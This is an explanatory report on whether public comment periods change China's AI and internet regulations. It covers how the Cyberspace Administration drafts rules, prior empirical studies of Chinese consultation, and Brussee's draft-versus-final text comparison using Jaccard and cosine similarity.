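# Does Public Consultation Change Chinese AI Regulations?

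## How China drafts AI rules and asks for comments

China regulates artificial intelligence mainly through binding rules that central government agencies write. For most of these rules, the agency in charge first publishes a draft, invites written comments from anyone for about a month, and later issues a final version. Scholars call this procedure notice-and-comment consultation. Final versions range from almost word-for-word copies of the draft to substantially different texts, and researchers disagree about how much the comments affect the final text.

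Draft rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can change a lot or very little after public consultation. In April 2023 the CAC published draft measures on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Only 64 days after the comment period closed, it issued a heavily rewritten text that no longer covered research or services closed to the public. The Cybersecurity Review Measures of 2022, which govern national-security checks on network products and data processing, also went through consultation but barely changed, although 13 agencies signed them. Brussee (2026) documents both cases in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, a Leiden University study. The formal procedure was much the same in each, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. Brussee tentatively suggests that the second text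 changed little because its subject was too close to national security for the leadership to leave much room for changes.

### Who makes the rules

Chinese legal documents form a hierarchy, and a lower document may not contradict a higher one. The National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws, which rank highest. The original Legislation Law, the statute on how China makes law, reserved certain subjects for laws, including crimes, punishments and compulsory measures that restrict personal freedom (National People's Congress, 2000). An agency therefore cannot create a new crime through an AI rule.

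Administrative regulations rank next. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues them. Outside defence matters, a document is an administrative regulation if and only if the premier has signed a State Council order promulgating it, according to NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025).

Departmental rules rank below these. One or more central agencies issue them within their own fields, and most of China's AI rules are of this type. The State Council (2017) amended the procedure for making these rules to bar agencies from reducing anyone's rights or adding to anyone's duties without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Agencies also issue "administrative normative documents", which rank lower and have looser procedural requirements. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical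 standards with detailed requirements that let a company test whether it complies with a broadly worded rule.

Most of these types can appear in a single month. *新法规目录 2026年5月* (2026), the May issue of a monthly catalogue of new legislation from the Chinese law firm Han Kun Law Offices, lists a State Council regulation on outward investment, a rule on distributing online content through multiple channels that the CAC issued with four other agencies, and a TC260 guide to the ethics and safety of AI applications. It also lists eight national technical guidance documents, including one on the architecture for connecting AI agents.

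China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council promised to speed up work on one in its 2026 plan, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), but none of the 14 draft laws it scheduled for submission to the legislature that year is an AI bill. For now, China regulates AI mainly through departmental rules, and the CAC leads the drafting of most of them.

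The CAC is functionally an institution of the Communist Party, controlled by the Party's Central Propaganda Department, according to Brussee, who draws on earlier work by the legal scholars Jamie Horsley and Rogier Creemers. It also has a state "nameplate", a second official identity that it uses to issue rules and punish violations. Its Party identity appears to give it weight over ordinary ministries, and its state identity ties it to administrative law. Ministries normally publish an inventory of their responsibilities and internal structure, but the CAC does not.

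Even so, the CAC may make departmental rules only within the authority that higher bodies have given it. Where a subject falls partly in another agency's field, the CAC must work with that agency or go through the State Council. In its work rules, the State Council (2008) already required either a State Council regulation or a joint rule for matters within the powers of two or more departments. Agencies that sign a joint rule with the lead agency are called co-issuing agencies. For AI and internet rules, they often include the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the technology industry, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Seven agencies in all signed the generative AI measures. A long list of signatures is a sign that several agencies with different interests had to accept the text.

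### From internal draft to final text

Agencies start work on a rule well before the public hears of it. They draw up annual rulemaking plans and may ask the public for ideas at that stage, but they don't have to. The lead agency then prepares a draft, often after hearing from other agencies and invited experts. Brussee notes that by the time a draft is made public, it is typically at an advanced stage and the internal deliberations have finished. This is one reason earlier scholars expected few changes afterwards.

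The agency then publishes the draft with a notice that gives a deadline and an address for comments. The form is much the same across the central government. *公安部就修订《公安机关办理行政案件程序规定》公开征求意见* (Li, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a typical case. On 30 October 2026, the police ministry published a draft on how officers handle administrative cases. It took comments by email or letter until 28 November, which is 30 days counting both the first and last days.

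The CAC accepts comments by email and letter, and for legislative documents it usually also accepts them through the Ministry of Justice's online portal for opinions on legislation. Citizens, companies, universities, civil society groups and foreigners can all use these channels. Commenters have no established way to discuss a point with the drafters, and there is usually only one round of comments.

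After the comment deadline, the draft is revised, and who reviews it depends on the type of rule. For a State Council regulation, the Ministry of Justice reviews the draft on the cabinet's behalf, revises it again and may run a second public consultation. For a departmental rule, the issuing department's own legal office examines the draft. That office should circulate it to other parts of government and selected outsiders, and may also consult the public a second time. A typical AI rule is a departmental rule, so the agency that wrote the draft also receives the comments and judges their merit.

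The last steps are approval, co-signing and issue. Under the 2017 amendments, an agency making a rule on a major economic or social matter must report it to the Party committee or Party group at its own level. Co-issuing agencies add their names, and the lead agency publishes the final text with an effective date, which can be several months away. The May 2026 five-agency rule on online content distribution, for example, took effect on 1 September.

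### The legal duty to consult

Article 5 of the Legislation Law of 2000 set out the principle that the people should be able to take part in legislation through various channels, but it did not fix a comment period. The State Council wrote procedures to carry out the law in 2001 and revised them in December 2017, with effect from 1 May 2018. Horsley's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (The Regulatory Review, 2018) reports that the revision added requirements for agencies to publish most draft regulations and rules, take written comments for a period that is "in general" at least 30 days, and hold public hearings on controversial draft rules.

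The exceptions are broad. The State Council can decide not to publish a draft regulation, and an agency can withhold a draft rule that it must keep secret. The phrase "in general" allows shorter periods, and the procedures give no examples of when those would be appropriate. Foreign companies had asked for at least 60 to 90 days because they must translate the draft and then their own comments, but they did not get a longer minimum.

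Enforcement is weak too. Members of the public cannot challenge a regulation in court, but they can ask the State Council or the NPC Standing Committee to review a rule that conflicts with a higher law. They can also, in principle, sue an agency that infringed their rights by violating procedure, though Horsley thought it unclear whether a court would hear a complaint about a missing comment period.

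The CAC has asked for comments on draft rules since at least 2016. Since 2019 it has also systematically sought comments on its normative documents, although the State Council requires this only for major administrative decisions. This makes it hard to argue that the CAC consults only when the law requires it, but it does not show that the CAC uses the comments.

In May 2026 the State Council revised the procedures again, but only for its own administrative regulations. The revision took effect on 1 July and requires drafters to seek the views of companies, industry associations and chambers of commerce as well as citizens, a Ministry of Justice official told the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper (Zhang, 2026). It also created a fast track for urgent regulations that are narrow in scope and free of major disagreement. Most AI rules are departmental rules, which have separate procedures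 that the State Council listed for amendment in its 2026 plan.

### What outsiders cannot see

The CAC never publishes the comments it receives, so outsiders cannot learn from it which companies or citizens wrote in, or which clauses they objected to. No rule requires it to publish them. The 2018 procedures also do not require agencies to release hearing transcripts or the advice of outside experts, or to explain publicly how drafters used the input. Horsley found the lack of a required public explanation particularly disappointing, since drafters must already write an explanation of the draft for the officials who review it. A public version would take little extra work.

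The legislature is more open than the CAC. By early September 2026 it had published draft laws for comment 30 times that year and received 186,000 comments in some 89,000 submissions, according to its spokesman Song Rui in 中国网's *今年已有30件次法律草案公布征求意见 公民参与立法渠道更加便捷畅通* (2026), a report on a state news site. Song added that the legislature's legal affairs commission regularly reports on the comments and the public can learn which suggestions it adopted. This is the legislature's own account, and a tally of adopted suggestions does not prove that lawmakers would have acted differently without them. But it gives researchers something to check, which they don't have for the CAC.

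The CAC also issues some documents under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and has never opened any of these for public comment. It does not consult the public on policy documents either, as distinct from rules. Any study of Chinese consultation on AI therefore covers only what the CAC does as a state regulator.

The third gap is closed-door consultation. The CAC regularly invites selected companies and experts to meet officials in private, usually separately from the public comment period. *Rulemaking in China*, an article by Barry from the US-China Business Council, a trade association, describes workshops and one-on-one meetings between officials and interested parties as routine in Chinese government. Many foreign companies keep government-affairs staff in Beijing partly for such meetings. Outsiders learn what was said only if a participant tells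 them.

### Change, influence and the four rival causes

Because of this secrecy, it is hard to show why a rule changed. A change is a difference between the published draft and the final text, and anyone can find one by comparing the two, which together make up a draft-final pair. Influence means that a comment caused the change.

Counting the words that changed between a draft and the final text can exaggerate the influence of public comments or miss it. Officials may rewrite a clause for reasons that no commenter raised. Comments may also matter without changing the text. For example, if a ministry wants to delete a safeguard and commenters persuade the Cyberspace Administration of China to keep it, the safeguard will read the same in both versions. Agencies may also soften a draft before publishing it because they expect objections, in which case the consultation has an effect before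 it begins.

When a text does change, there are four possible causes.

- **Public comments.** Someone uses the email, letter or portal channel, and the drafters act on the point. The best evidence comes from commenters who publish their own submissions, as some Chinese experts did with the generative AI draft, since outsiders can then compare a dated proposal with the final wording.
- **Closed-door consultation.** A company, expert or association makes its case in a meeting or a private submission. During the drafting of China's E-Commerce Law, internet companies sent reports straight to the leadership, won its support and saw their own practices written into the draft. Brussee warns that private negotiation may also continue while the public comment period is running.
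- **Bargaining between agencies.** Another ministry wants its powers protected, or fears that a rule will hurt an industry it promotes. The CAC has fought turf wars with the Ministry of Public Security over online content and data. New co-issuing agencies on the final text, or new clauses that assign them work, point to this cause.
- **Outside events.** Something happens in the world that alters what the leadership wants from the rule. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 appears to have prompted the generative AI draft in the first place, and the CAC had not used the term "generative artificial intelligence" in any policy document before it. A new product, a scandal or a shift in Party priorities can just as well overtake a draft that is already out for comment.

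These causes often work together. A technology company might send a written comment, repeat it in a private meeting, and persuade the industry ministry to make the same case to the CAC, while a foreign competitor's new product makes officials more willing to listen. The final text would look the same whichever of these mattered most.

A match between a comment and a later change is weak evidence that the comment caused the change if many people were asking for the same thing. It is much stronger evidence if the final text adopts an unusual phrase or solution that only one commenter had proposed. A comment cannot have shaped a clause that the drafters settled before the CAC received it, but outsiders rarely know when a clause was settled because the CAC publishes only the first public draft and the final text.

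## What studies of Chinese online consultation have found

Researchers were studying notice-and-comment consultation in China well before the first AI rules appeared, mostly in fields such as health care, transport and schooling. Most counted consultations, comments or official replies, and only a few compared drafts with final texts. Their results still matter for AI, because it is hard to tell whether an AI rule changed unusually much without knowing how much rules normally change.

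### Consultative authoritarianism and the rival view

Much of this research starts from the theory of consultative authoritarianism, which holds that a one-party state can ask people for their views on policy, and sometimes act on them, without giving up any power to decide. Leaders who face no competitive elections and who censor the press have trouble finding out which policies are failing, and consultation gives them some of that information. It may also make people more willing to accept a rule. Truex (2017), in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, describes participation channels as meant both to improve policymaking and to make citizens feel that the regime responds to them. Officials can create that feeling even if they don't change the draft.

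Notice-and-comment consultation is one of several such channels. Local governments also run online mailboxes, where residents ask about welfare benefits or make demands about urban construction. Officials in the coastal city of Wenling have tried deliberative polling, in which moderators help a random sample of residents discuss local budgets and building projects with each other. In notice-and-comment consultation, people write in separately and officials alone decide.

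The rival view is that consultation is mostly for show, and that officials settle the text before publishing the draft and change little after receiving comments. A milder version treats consultation as a safety valve that lets people express anger where officials can see it and where it is less likely to turn into protest.

Chinese law makes it easy for agencies to consult the public only for display, because they need not explain publicly how they used the comments and face little legal risk from the courts. In *行政机关如何回应公众意见?* ("How should administrative agencies respond to public comments?"), Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, contrasts this with the United States. American law does not expressly require agencies to answer comments either, only to consider them and give a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. American agencies nevertheless answer the main points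 in detail. Shen thinks the chief reason is that courts may refuse to uphold a rule if the agency did not reasonably answer an important objection.

Both views could be right about different agencies. In the earlier studies that Brussee reviews, some authorities consulted when support for a project was uncertain and ignored consultation when they had enough support. Some local governments used consultation to repair a failing policy, and others used it to improve their image.

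The theories make different predictions. If officials want information, they should pay more attention to a detailed comment than to a bare "I agree", and they should change a draft when comments expose a fault. If they consult the public for show, they should answer politely and leave the text alone. Researchers can check the replies only if an agency publishes them, and to check the text they need the draft, the comments and the final version, all three of which few Chinese agencies release.

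### Did the practice last?

There were good reasons to expect agencies to drop consultation. Chinese officials win promotion partly by launching new reforms, so they have little to gain from continuing a predecessor's. Some of Wenling's deliberative polls ended when a supportive official moved to another post. China also became more centralised under Xi Jinping, and in 2018 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

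Balla and Xie (2021), in *Diffusion or Abandonment?*, examined the same 55 government websites in 2014 and again in 2021, looking for pages that published draft laws or rules and invited comments. Steven Balla is a political scientist at George Washington University and took part in most of the large counting studies in this field.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies with a consultation page (of 55) | 36 | 48 |
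| Central ministries among them (of 24) | 15 | 19 |
| Provincial governments among them (of 31) | 21 | 29 |
| Average consultations per body per month | 0.79 | 2.05 |
| Consulting bodies that published information on what comments contained | 7 of 36 | 19 of 48 |

Between the two audits, fifteen bodies began consulting the public and three stopped. All five ministries with economic portfolios consulted in both years, which fits China's promise of more open economic policymaking when it joined the World Trade Organization. Two of the three bodies that stopped were the National Ethnic Affairs Commission and the Ministry of Public Security, both of which handle politically sensitive matters. The Ministry of Public Security is relevant to AI because it often co-signs the CAC's rules. It has since consulted again at least once, on the October 2026 draft about administrative cases.

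Among the bodies that consulted in both years, the number of provinces that published information on the content of comments rose from four to twelve, while the number of ministries stayed at three. Balla and Xie concluded that the reform is durable, but that more research is needed to show whether it is more than "a veneer of transparency". A website audit cannot answer that question, because it records only whether a page exists and how often officials use it.

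Officials may also be consulting more often while listening less. *Responsive Authoritarianism in China* (2019), a review essay from CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, reports that recent studies seem to show officials becoming less responsive to citizens under Xi. The essay covers responsiveness in general, including through government portals, after protests and on social media. Teets's *Evaluating the Impact of Xi's "Responsive Government" Reforms on Policy Deliberation* compares public comments on the Charity Law in 2016 and 2023, and asks whether comments from isolated individuals can replace the earlier collective discussion.

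### Who sends comments

*Online Consultation and the Institutionalization of Transparency and Participation in Chinese Policymaking* (Balla and Xie, 2020) examines who submits comments to two government bodies that published online the comments they received. The Ministry of Commerce ran 189 consultations between 2002 and 2016 and received 2,657 comments. The city government of Guangzhou, a large southern city with a record of open-government experiments, ran 137 between 2010 and 2016 and received 9,098.

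The typical draft at both bodies drew fewer than ten comments, and nearly 90% of drafts drew fewer than 50, according to *The Eagle and the Dragon* (2019), a George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center commentary on the same data. Both researchers worked at the centre. A few drafts drew far more. Guangzhou's proposal to make elementary schools offer after-school programmes received 4,807 comments, more than half of the city's total for the whole period. Parents strongly supported the plan and teachers firmly opposed it.

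These comment volumes are close to American ones. A study of 463 actions by the US Department of Transportation found a median of 13 comments per proposal. The two countries differ more in who comments. Several studies of American rulemaking have found that businesses participate most actively. At China's Ministry of Commerce, local governments sent the most comments, followed by private companies, individuals, non-profit organisations and universities. In Guangzhou, most comments came from ordinary residents, who wrote about subjects such as their children's after-school care and the use of electric bicycles.

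The ministry's ranking depends on what commenters chose to disclose, since naming an organisation was optional. It still makes public comments harder to separate from bargaining inside the state. A provincial trade bureau that emails the Ministry of Commerce during the comment period is using the public channel, but it is also one part of the state lobbying another. If the ministry then changes the draft, it is responding to a comment, but not to the public in the usual sense.

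American and Chinese companies may also differ in how much they need other channels. The figures don't measure how much influence companies had through private meetings, so the low share of company comments at the Ministry of Commerce is poor evidence that companies had little say.

*Transparency, Participation, and the Institutionalization of Governance Reform in China*, a conference presentation of the same data by Xie and Balla (2019), includes examples of the comments. A newspaper courier opposed Guangzhou's proposed ban on electric bicycles because the bikes cut delivery times in half. Another commenter complained that Shanghai's rules counted her husband as an only child, because his brother had died young, while Guangdong's health authorities did not. Comments like these contain facts that a drafter might not know. But Xie and Balla judged that the comments overall were modest in number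 and carried too little professional expertise, and thought consultation might have worked partly as a safety valve. In the published article, they concluded that the two bodies had made transparency routine but had not consistently increased participation.

The Ministry of Commerce and Guangzhou were among the most open authorities in China, which is why the comments they received were available to study. Studies of them probably give a flattering picture of Chinese consultation as a whole.

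### What agencies reply

The largest study, *Notice the Comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2022), examines official replies. It searched the websites of 26 central ministries and 32 local governments (provinces, provincial-level cities and Guangzhou). Only 16 of the 58 published both the comments, in full or in summary, and their replies. These 16 had 1,233 consultations online, dating from 2004 to 2020, and 86% were from local governments. The study found replies to comments in 599 of the consultations, or 49%. In the rest, the organisation did not even disclose whether anyone had commented.

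Replies either answer comments one by one or summarise the whole set. The Ministry of Transport published a summary in 2019 after consulting on traffic safety for inland rivers. It reported that it had received 221 comments, mainly about navigation, berthing, security and legal liability, and that it planned to adopt 53 and not adopt 167. Readers cannot tell from such a summary which suggestions were accepted or who made them.

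Replies averaged 703 Chinese characters, and 12% had fewer than 100. Replies whose dates the researchers could find came an average of 49 days after comments closed.

Governments took a position on the comments in 382 of the 599 replies, and in 72% of those they agreed with all or most of the comments. This figure counts each consultation equally, however many comments it received. Agreement was less common for individual comments. Seven local governments published both full comments and individual replies, providing 653 pairs. They took a position in 594 of these, agreeing with 40% of the comments, disagreeing with 49% and partly agreeing with the rest. They gave a reason in 85% of cases.

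The theory of consultative authoritarianism predicts that officials will look for useful information, and the replies support this only in part. Longer comments got longer replies and were more likely to get a reason. Critical comments got longer replies than approving ones and were given reasons more often, even though governments agreed with them less. But commenters who cited professional expertise or personal experience did no better than others, and comments that recommended a specific change to the draft got shorter replies and more refusals. An official trying to improve the draft would presumably value those comments most, though vague requests are also easier to agree with than precise amendments.

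#### Ministries against local governments

The two central ministries in the sample, the Ministry of Transport and the People's Bank of China, were less responsive than the local governments. On average, they replied 42 days later and wrote 626 fewer characters, and they were less likely to agree. These gaps remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as the number of comments, the length of the draft and the length of the comment period. Replies varied widely around these averages. All the measured factors together, including the kind of government, explained only about 4% of the variation in reply length.

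Balla and colleagues suggest that local governments need the information more than the ministries do. Beijing leaves them with a lot of policymaking but often not enough money or staff, so comments from residents are a cheap source of advice. The two ministries did better at replying. They had published a reply for every one of their consultations with data complete enough to include in the comparison.

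The published article (Balla, Wan and colleagues 2025, in *Governance*) is firmer than the working paper on some of these points. In the working paper, the researchers found that the subject of a draft mostly made no difference, except that drafts with more comments were somewhat more likely to get a public reply. Attention did not make the replies longer or friendlier. In the article, they list responsiveness in salient policy areas among their main findings, alongside responsiveness to long and critical comments. They also describe central ministries as "relatively unresponsive" and conclude that significant parts of Chinese policymaking lack robust attention to public opinion. The result for central ministries matters more here because this report is about the central government's AI rules.

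#### Why a friendly reply does not prove a changed text

In the working paper, the researchers did not compare drafts with final texts, and they acknowledge that replies expressing agreement might be "merely window dressing". This could happen in several ways. An agency can agree with a comment that praises the draft or asks for something the draft already contains. It can also promise an amendment that another office later removes, or agree with a suggestion and then write something different.

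Their own example from Jiangsu province shows how small the stakes can be. A commenter on an education reform asked the government to "steadily advance" changes to the examination and admissions system. The provincial education bureau agreed to adopt the suggestion and replied that the text would now read "actively and prudently advance". Anyone tallying replies would count this as a success, but a school or a student would struggle to find any difference in practice.

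The measure in *Notice the Comment?* can also understate an agency's responsiveness. An agency that publishes no replies may still rewrite its draft heavily, as the CAC did with the generative AI measures. By that measure, the CAC would count as entirely unresponsive in that case.

These findings may also not apply to AI regulation. Balla and colleagues audited cabinet-level departments of the State Council, and the CAC is not one. The two ministries they could study deal with subjects like river traffic and banking, and the seven governments behind the comment-by-comment figures were all local. All 16 bodies were unusually open, so the researchers suggest treating their results as an upper limit for the whole country. If that is right, the CAC should treat commenters less well than these bodies did. The data don't show how often the CAC changes its position.

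The researchers add that American notice-and-comment has its own sceptics, one of whom compared it to Kabuki theatre. Studies there have found that, more often than not, public input is not associated with major changes between the proposed and final rules. If a Chinese rule barely changes after consultation, that is therefore not by itself evidence that the consultation was an authoritarian sham.

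### Tracing comments into the text: health care in 2008

The best evidence that Chinese public comments can change a central policy comes from health care. In 2008 the government published a blueprint for reforming the whole health care system and invited opinions online. It collected 27,899 comments and later issued a revised draft. In *Authoritarian responsiveness*, Kornreich (2019) recorded the requests in a random 2% of the comments (roughly 560), then checked whether the provisions that commenters wanted changed were the ones that changed.

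The more comments called for a revision, the more likely the government was to make it. The effect remained after Kornreich controlled for media coverage of the reform at the time and the preferences of the ministries involved. This design is stronger than counting replies because it measures changes to the text itself and tries to separate the effect of public comments from two of the main alternative explanations.

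The government was more responsive to "street-level implementers", the people who would have to carry out the reform, than to other social groups. In *The politics of consultative authoritarianism*, a 2019 dissertation that includes the same study, Kornreich argues that officials needed the implementers' cooperation for the policy to run smoothly. If that logic holds for AI, the obvious counterparts to these implementers would be the companies that must build the filters, labels and reporting systems.

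The Regulatory Review's *Citizen Feedback in Chinese Policymaking* describes a set of comments that often went into great depth. Most drew on professional experience or research, and critics far outnumbered supporters. One commenter wrote that "this plan basically cheats us" and threatened the officials responsible. By contrast, in the seven local governments that Balla and colleagues studied, only 4% of the comments that addressed the draft were negative, and 8% of all comments mentioned expertise or personal experience.

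Health care in 2008 may be close to the best case for public influence. The subject touched every household, thousands of knowledgeable people wrote in, and the government published their comments online. The consultation also took place before Xi took power. Kornreich controls for media coverage and ministries' preferences, but private lobbying by a hospital group whose staff also posted online would be hard to detect. Nobody can repeat the study for an AI rule, because the CAC does not release the comments it receives.

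Kornreich's dissertation also examines closed-door consultation, comparing the health-care reform with a 2010 education reform. It finds that when ministries agree, the lead officials tend to invite like-minded experts and limit debate. When ministries are in serious conflict, those that feel weak push to include more advisers, which leads to a broader range of opinion and real debate. This implies that outside experts gain influence partly because some agency inside the government needs allies.

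### Tracing changes through the legislature

Studies of the National People's Congress have also found that bureaucratic interests matter, although they disagree about the direction of the effect. Jiang (2024), in *Not just rubber-stamping*, compared 167 bills from 2008 to 2022 before and after the legislature handled them, using text reuse to measure how much of each bill's original wording survived in the law. Jiang found a moderately high level of amendment, with large differences between bills. The legislature changed a bill more when more ministries and provinces took part. Jiang found no support for the idea that public opinion drove the changes.

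Yang et al. found nearly the opposite with similar material. They studied 133 pairs of bills and laws from 2008 to 2023 and measured change by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Bills changed more when the public was concerned about the subject and when the Party paid attention to it, and less when government agencies were fragmented. In their case study of the Food Safety Law, competing agencies left the draft ambiguous, and public concern then weakened their resistance and helped the legislature reach agreement.

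The two studies may be measuring different things under similar names. The number of ministries that speak up in the legislature could be high because the bill is open to change, while fragmentation in Yang et al.'s sense may describe agencies that block each other. There is some evidence that public concern causes change, but the role of the ministries will remain unsettled at least until someone applies both sets of measures to the same bills.

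A 2026 study by Jiang shows the bargaining more clearly. Jiang examined 45 government bills for which three versions were public: the State Council's draft, the version sent to the legislature and the law as passed. In 40 of them, the legislature undid at least one change that the government had made before sending it the bill. Jiang found 158 of these "reversions", often about who the law should cover, which agency should enforce it and what the penalties should be.

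The 2014 revision of the Environmental Protection Law shows how a ministry can use publicity to win a dispute within the government. The environment ministry had proposed strong new powers, but a committee of the legislature wrote a weaker draft that suited the economic planning agency and local governments. When the committee's draft became public, the ministry published a detailed critique, gathered support from experts and civil society groups, and won significant changes. An outsider who saw only the experts' comments and the final law might have credited the public with changes that the ministry had sought from the start.

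Most AI rules never reach the legislature, so a ministry that loses an argument over a departmental rule cannot reopen it there. It therefore has more reason to press its case before the final text comes out, including during the comment period.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the E-Commerce Law

Only one of the earlier studies deals closely with the CAC. Deng and Liu's *Consultative Authoritarianism* (2017) compared the drafting of two internet laws. Consultation changed little in the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature passed in 2016. The CAC played a leading part in the drafting, and according to Brussee's account of the study, its superior status made it unlikely that other agencies could get their priorities into the text. Consultation had more effect on the E-Commerce Law because internet companies had won the leadership's support. Deng and Liu also argued that a draft leaves little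 room for revision once it is public, which would give the most influence to those involved before then.

The comparison is useful, but the two laws differed in several ways at once, including their subject, their lead drafters and how much money companies stood to lose, so it is difficult to tell which of these made the difference. The E-Commerce Law was also still a draft when the article appeared, and the legislature passed it in August 2018. Both texts were laws, which take years and go through several readings, whereas the CAC can finish a departmental rule in a few months. A rule written that quickly may have more left to fix when it reaches the public. Brussee objects that Deng and Liu's account would not lead anyone to expect the rewriting of the generative AI measures, and that small case studies spread across different fields and agencies make it hard to say why.

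## Twenty-five internet rules compared, draft against final

Brussee tried to avoid that problem by studying a single agency, which rules out differences in budgets and habits between agencies. The CAC led the drafting of every document in the 2026 study, and their subjects range from censorship to children's personal data.

The CAC is also a hard test for the theory of consultative authoritarianism. Scholars have described it as single-minded about security, and Brussee treats it as a worst case. If public comments can change drafts there, they can probably change them at agencies that care less about security, but we could infer little about those agencies from finding no effect at the CAC.

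### Which documents the study covers

The study runs from 2014, when the State Council put the CAC in charge of online content, to the end of 2023. Brussee collected 49 final documents, made up of departmental rules, administrative normative documents and two State Council regulations that the CAC had drafted. A manual search found 33 drafts, but the CAC had not yet finalised eight of them, which left 25 draft-final pairs.

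About half of the final documents therefore have no draft to compare them with. The eight unfinished drafts are a more interesting gap, because if the CAC shelved one of them over objections, consultation had the largest possible effect on that rule and the study could not count it.

Old drafts may also have vanished from the web, which would make it look as if no consultation had taken place. Brussee (2024), in *Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy*, warned that nobody had analysed how the availability of Chinese policy documents varies over time, so researchers may mistake a change in transparency for a change in policy.

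### How to score a change

Brussee measured change with two scores, Jaccard similarity and cosine similarity. Both run from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 means the texts do not differ on that measure. As an invented example, suppose a draft says that a "provider must ensure accurate data", and the final text says that a "provider must improve accurate data quality".

Jaccard similarity divides the number of words the two clauses share by the number of different words they contain together. The clauses share four words (provider, must, accurate, data). "Ensure" appears only in the draft, and "improve" and "quality" appear only in the final text, which makes seven different words in total. The score is 4/7, or 0.57.

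Cosine similarity multiplies each word's count in the draft by its count in the final text, adds up the products, and divides by the "length" of each list of counts, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. Here every count is 0 or 1 and four words appear in both texts, so the sum of the products is 4. The draft has five words that each occur once, so its length is √5, and the final text's length is √6. The score is 4/(√5 × √6) = 4/√30, or 0.73.

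Cosine and Jaccard similarity can differ on the same edit. If the final text repeated the whole draft twice, cosine similarity would still be 1, because the word proportions would be the same. Jaccard similarity is more sensitive to a new concept that appears once or twice. It makes sense to report both, as Brussee does, and to trust a pattern more if it appears in both.

Neither score measures legal effect. In the invented clause, "ensure" means the provider is responsible for the result, while "improve" means it only has to make an effort. That difference could determine whether a company has broken the law, but replacing "ensure" with "guarantee" would lower the scores just as much as replacing it with "improve".

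A few added words can matter even more. Suppose a draft covers companies that "provide AI services", and the final text covers companies that "provide AI services to the public". If half of all AI services run only inside companies and laboratories, the three new words halve the rule's reach. If the draft had 500 different words, each used once, adding these three would lower Jaccard similarity only to 500/503, or 0.994, and cosine similarity to 0.997. If "to", "the" and "public" already occur elsewhere in the text, which is likely, Jaccard similarity does not change.

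Cosine similarity can also overstate how much a rule changed. If drafters replace "provider" with "operator" throughout, the score may fall sharply although nobody's duties have changed.

#### Would another measure do better?

Word counts also ignore order, so "the provider may refuse the user" and "the user may refuse the provider" score as identical on both measures. Edit distance, which Yang et al. used for the national legislature, takes order into account and shows where each edit is. For the invented clause, it would count one substitution and one insertion.

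Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, argue that edit distance suits legal drafting because most of a draft carries over into the next version and political fights concern its exact wording. If drafters move an article to another chapter, the standard edit-distance algorithm counts the whole article as deleted and added again, so Hermansson and Cross built a version that counts the move as one operation.

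They tested both versions on 20 EU laws for which other researchers had counted the substantive amendments by hand. Their version explained 84% of the variation in the hand counts, and the standard one 73%. An earlier attempt with Wordfish, a program that works from word frequencies, had identified whether Parliament or the Council came closer to the final text in only nine of the 20 cases. Wordfish was designed to place parties on an ideological scale, though, so its result is not direct evidence against cosine or Jaccard similarity.

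Edit distance would still count "to the public" as three inserted words. Hermansson and Cross themselves tell researchers to consider whether the changes they count are meaningful.

Brussee's own data include an example of this problem. The Cybersecurity Review Measures of 2022 hardly changed between draft and final text, but "data processors" in the draft became "network platform operators" in the final text, according to White & Case's *China Issued New Measures for Cybersecurity Review in 2022*. The law firm Linklaters also found few substantive changes, but thought the narrower term was the most significant of them. The final text does not define "network platform", so companies could not tell how many of them the rule no longer covered. White & Case read the final measures as keeping the draft's wider scope, and a similarity score cannot show which firm was right.

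### Four possible explanations

Brussee tested four hypotheses about why some CAC drafts change more than others.

1. **Policy preference.** Drafts change more where the CAC has weaker views of its own. The political scientist Dimitar Gueorguiev had suggested that authoritarian officials ask for opinions mainly where they have room to give way, but the evidence had consisted of individual cases.
2. **Social contention.** Drafts change more on subjects that people argue about, because officials may want to calm them.
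3. **Bureaucratic complexity.** The number of agencies involved makes only a limited difference. Brussee expected this because earlier work described the CAC as powerful enough to push other agencies aside.
4. **Novelty.** Drafts change more if they cover a new technology or introduce a new way of regulating, since the CAC is still learning.

Brussee measured complexity by counting the agencies that issued each final text, and judged the other three factors by hand. Brussee rated preference and contention by topic, so every document on a topic got the same ratings. The table shows the ratings next to the pattern of change.

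| Topic | CAC's preference (judged) | Social contention (judged) | Change from draft to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection, including personal data | Low | High | More |
| AI and algorithms | Moderate | High | More |
| Data exports | Moderate | Low | More |
| Online content | High | High | Less |
| Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | High | Low | Less |
| The CAC's own procedures | High | Low | Less |

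"High" preference means a topic touches national security or could limit the CAC's own powers. AI is "moderate" because it is politically sensitive but also matters for the economy and international competition.

Brussee rated eight of the 25 documents as novel, including the period's three AI rules, on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (using algorithms to generate or alter media) and generative AI. One sign of novelty was the word "trial" or "provisional" in the title. This is a little circular, because officials can add such a label after consultation, as they did with the generative AI measures. Those measures would have counted as novel anyway, because they were the first of their kind.

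### What the comparison found

The strength of the CAC's policy preferences had the clearest link with how much a draft changed. The median Jaccard similarity between draft and final version was 0.53 for documents on which the CAC has weak preferences and 0.78 for those on which it has strong ones. If the two versions have equally large vocabularies, these scores mean that they share about 69% and 88% of their words, respectively. Cosine similarity showed the same pattern. A subheading in the article links stronger preferences with more change, but the data and the conclusion both show the opposite.

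Drafts also tended to change more when more agencies issued the final text. The correlation between the number of issuers and the similarity of draft to final text was −0.25 for Jaccard similarity and −0.38 for cosine similarity. This goes against Brussee's expectation that other agencies would hardly matter, but agrees with Jiang's finding that the national legislature amends bills more when more ministries and provinces take part.

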